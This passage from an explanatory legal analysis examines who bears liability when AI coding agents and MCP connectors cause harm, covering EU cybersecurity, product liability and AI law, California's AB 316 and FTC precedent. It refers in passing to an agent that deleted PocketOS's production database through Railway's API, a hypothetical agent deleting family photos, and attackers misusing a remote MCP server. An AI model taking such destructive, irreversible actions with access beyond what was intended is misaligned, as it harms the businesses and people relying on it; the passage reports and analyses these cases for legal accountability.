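| Host application installed on a computer | Inside, if a company supplies it commercially |
| Local connector that a company sells or supplies with its product | Inside |
| Free open-source connector that supports a company's paid service | Probably inside, because the company earns money through the service |
| Volunteer's open-source connector | Outside |
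| Remote connector that customers reach from other companies' hosts | Usually outside, as an online service |
| Remote connector that the same company's installed product needs | Inside, as part of that product |
| Skill containing only written instructions | Doubtful, because the Act defines software as computer code |

Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use fall into a special category, "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they cannot be fined. The foundation that now houses MCP would probably qualify as a steward of the developer kits. A company that builds a kit into a paid product still has a manufacturer's full duties.

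Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission published guidance on these boundaries on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities will probably use it as their reference, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. No court has yet applied either boundary to a connector.

The Act's exemption for online services leaves some of the riskiest defaults uncovered. Mittwald's remote MCP server probably falls outside the Act, even though attackers used it to take over customers' projects. Railway's platform is also mainly an online service. Its command-line tool is installed software that needs the API to work, so the Act might cover part of the API, but PocketOS's agent sent its request without that tool.

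Authorities can fine manufacturers that break the main security rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to anyone who lost data.

### Why the Product Liability Directive gives a business little

The EU's new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation when defective products harm them, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, so it covers many services that the Cyber Resilience Act does not. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

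A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can take cybersecurity requirements into account, so a claimant would have a stronger case if an unsafe default breached the Cyber Resilience Act. While a manufacturer controls a product's updates, it is also liable if it fails to supply a security update that the product needs to stay safe. It remains liable even if an attacker contributed to the damage, and it cannot limit its liability to the claimant by contract.

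PocketOS cannot benefit from any of this, because the directive allows only natural persons to claim. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and lost profit on its own. These exclusions would also rule out PocketOS's bookings, which are professional data, and most of its loss, which is financial.

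If a desktop agent deleted ten years of someone's family photographs because of a defective default, that person could claim the cost of recovering or restoring them, and the vendor's $100 cap would not apply. If a free backup existed, there might be no loss to compensate. A freelancer who kept client files in the same folder could claim for the photographs but not for the client files.

The directive also does not cover data that a thief only copies, because copying does not destroy or corrupt it. Victims of personal data theft have a separate right to compensation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

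Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a component that somebody else adds with its consent. According to the directive's introductory text, merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, does not count as consent. A host maker is therefore unlikely to be liable for every MCP server a user installs. It would be more likely to be liable for a connector it built into its own product. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a company that includes such software in a commercial product is liable for any defects that software causes.

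### AI providers, deployers and the defence of autonomy

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Cursor's maker would be a provider and PocketOS a deployer. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general coding agent usually does not count as high-risk, even with access to a production database.

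For a high-risk system, the provider has to manage risks, design for human oversight and protect against attacks. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The provider also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of tools it builds in, setting out the information and technical access they must give it, though most free open-source tools are exempt. A deployer can become the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a deployer that connects a general office agent to recruitment records and has it rank applicants could become the provider.

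A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Neither version of the Act gives someone who loses data a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a rental firm sued the booking company in California, the company could not argue in its defence that the agent chose to delete the database. Anysphere or Anthropic could not use that defence either.

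AB 316 does not create a new claim. A defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that another party shares the blame. The booking company could blame the hosting company's immediate deletion, while the hosting company could cite the token in the file. In effect, the law shifts the dispute from the model's actions to how each company handled access.

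A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special law. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and the case concerned bad information rather than an agent's action, but the decision supports holding a deploying organisation responsible to its customers.

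### What the US Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company's security claim is deceptive if it promises protection the company does not provide. The FTC could examine a claim like Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", although a case would depend on exactly what the company promised and what the product did. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

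In FTC v. Wyndham in 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be an unfair practice. The FTC has also applied this idea to default settings. Its 2016 case against the router maker ASUS concerned routers that all had "admin" as their default username and password. The preselected option for sharing a connected drive also opened that drive to anyone on the internet. ASUS settled and agreed to a security programme with independent checks for 20 years, so no court decided whether the defaults were unlawful.

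A connector vendor would probably argue that users could have avoided the harm by turning on read-only mode. That argument is stronger if the option is prominent and weaker if the vendor's own sample settings leave it off, as one of Supabase's samples did.

LabMD v. FTC (2018) limits what the FTC can order. An appeals court threw out an order requiring a company to overhaul its security to a standard of reasonableness, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to change a specific default would be much clearer. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and victims cannot sue under the provision that bans such practices. The FTC is therefore better able to make a vendor change its product than to get a customer repaid.

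### Who should bear the loss

Existing law leaves room for disagreement about who ought to pay. One view is that the party that sets the default should be responsible. CISA's 2023 guidance on secure software calls on manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to make safe settings the default. The White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of the same year went further and proposed legal liability for software makers that fail to take reasonable precautions. It argued against leaving the burden on end users or on open-source developers whose code is used in commercial products.

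In the PocketOS case, this view makes Railway responsible, because it made API deletions immediate and gave the broadest token to anyone who chose "No workspace". The view works less well for the Vercel breach, where Google set the default that lets employees connect unreviewed apps, Vercel set the default that left customers' environment variables readable, and Context.ai, which lost the tokens, set neither. A vendor could also avoid responsibility under such a rule by forcing every customer to choose a setting, even if most would choose badly.

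The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a different test in *The Costs of Accidents*, published in 1970. Calabresi argued that the loss should often fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. An older formula, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in United States v. Carroll Towing in 1947, helps to show when a precaution is worthwhile. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

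*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that each year a two-day delay on deletions costs a hosting company $1 per customer and saves one customer in 10,000 from losing $50,000. The delay prevents an expected loss of $5 per customer, so it is worth its cost. A separate daily backup might also be worthwhile, but every customer would have to arrange one, while the hosting company would build the delay only once. On these invented but modest figures, Calabresi's test also points to Railway.

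Under the test, Vercel is probably responsible for the exposure of its customers' secrets in the Vercel breach. It could have protected every customer by making environment variables unreadable by default, and required approval before an employee's app reached company data. This is less certain than for Railway, because nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got from a stolen token to the employee's whole Google account. A court needs such detail to compare precautions, which makes the test expensive to apply.

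Under the third view, whoever chose to use the agent bears the loss. Vercel takes this position towards its customers, reasoning that they decide how much access a tool receives. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more broadly that because an AI program has no intentions for the law to judge, the law should hold the people and companies that design and use it to objective standards of care. Their argument supports holding deployers responsible, but designers as well.

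Applying Vercel's version to PocketOS leaves the loss where the contracts already put it. It gives the rental firms one obvious company to claim from and encourages customers to look after their tokens and backups. But it gives Railway little reason to add a delay, which only Railway can build.

Vercel's terms make customers responsible for the tools they connect, and by the same principle Vercel is responsible in its own breach for the tool its employee connected. Customers had no say in the employee's choice of app and could not have inspected its permissions. Yet under Vercel's standard terms, a free-plan customer whose passwords leaked could claim at most $100, and only for losses the terms do not exclude.

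Outsiders are right to pursue the deployer first, because they usually cannot know which connector or token failed. The deployer should then be able to recover from a supplier that could have prevented the loss at lower cost. AB 316 allows this, since defendants can still dispute each other's share of the fault, but the liability caps in suppliers' contracts make it barely worthwhile.
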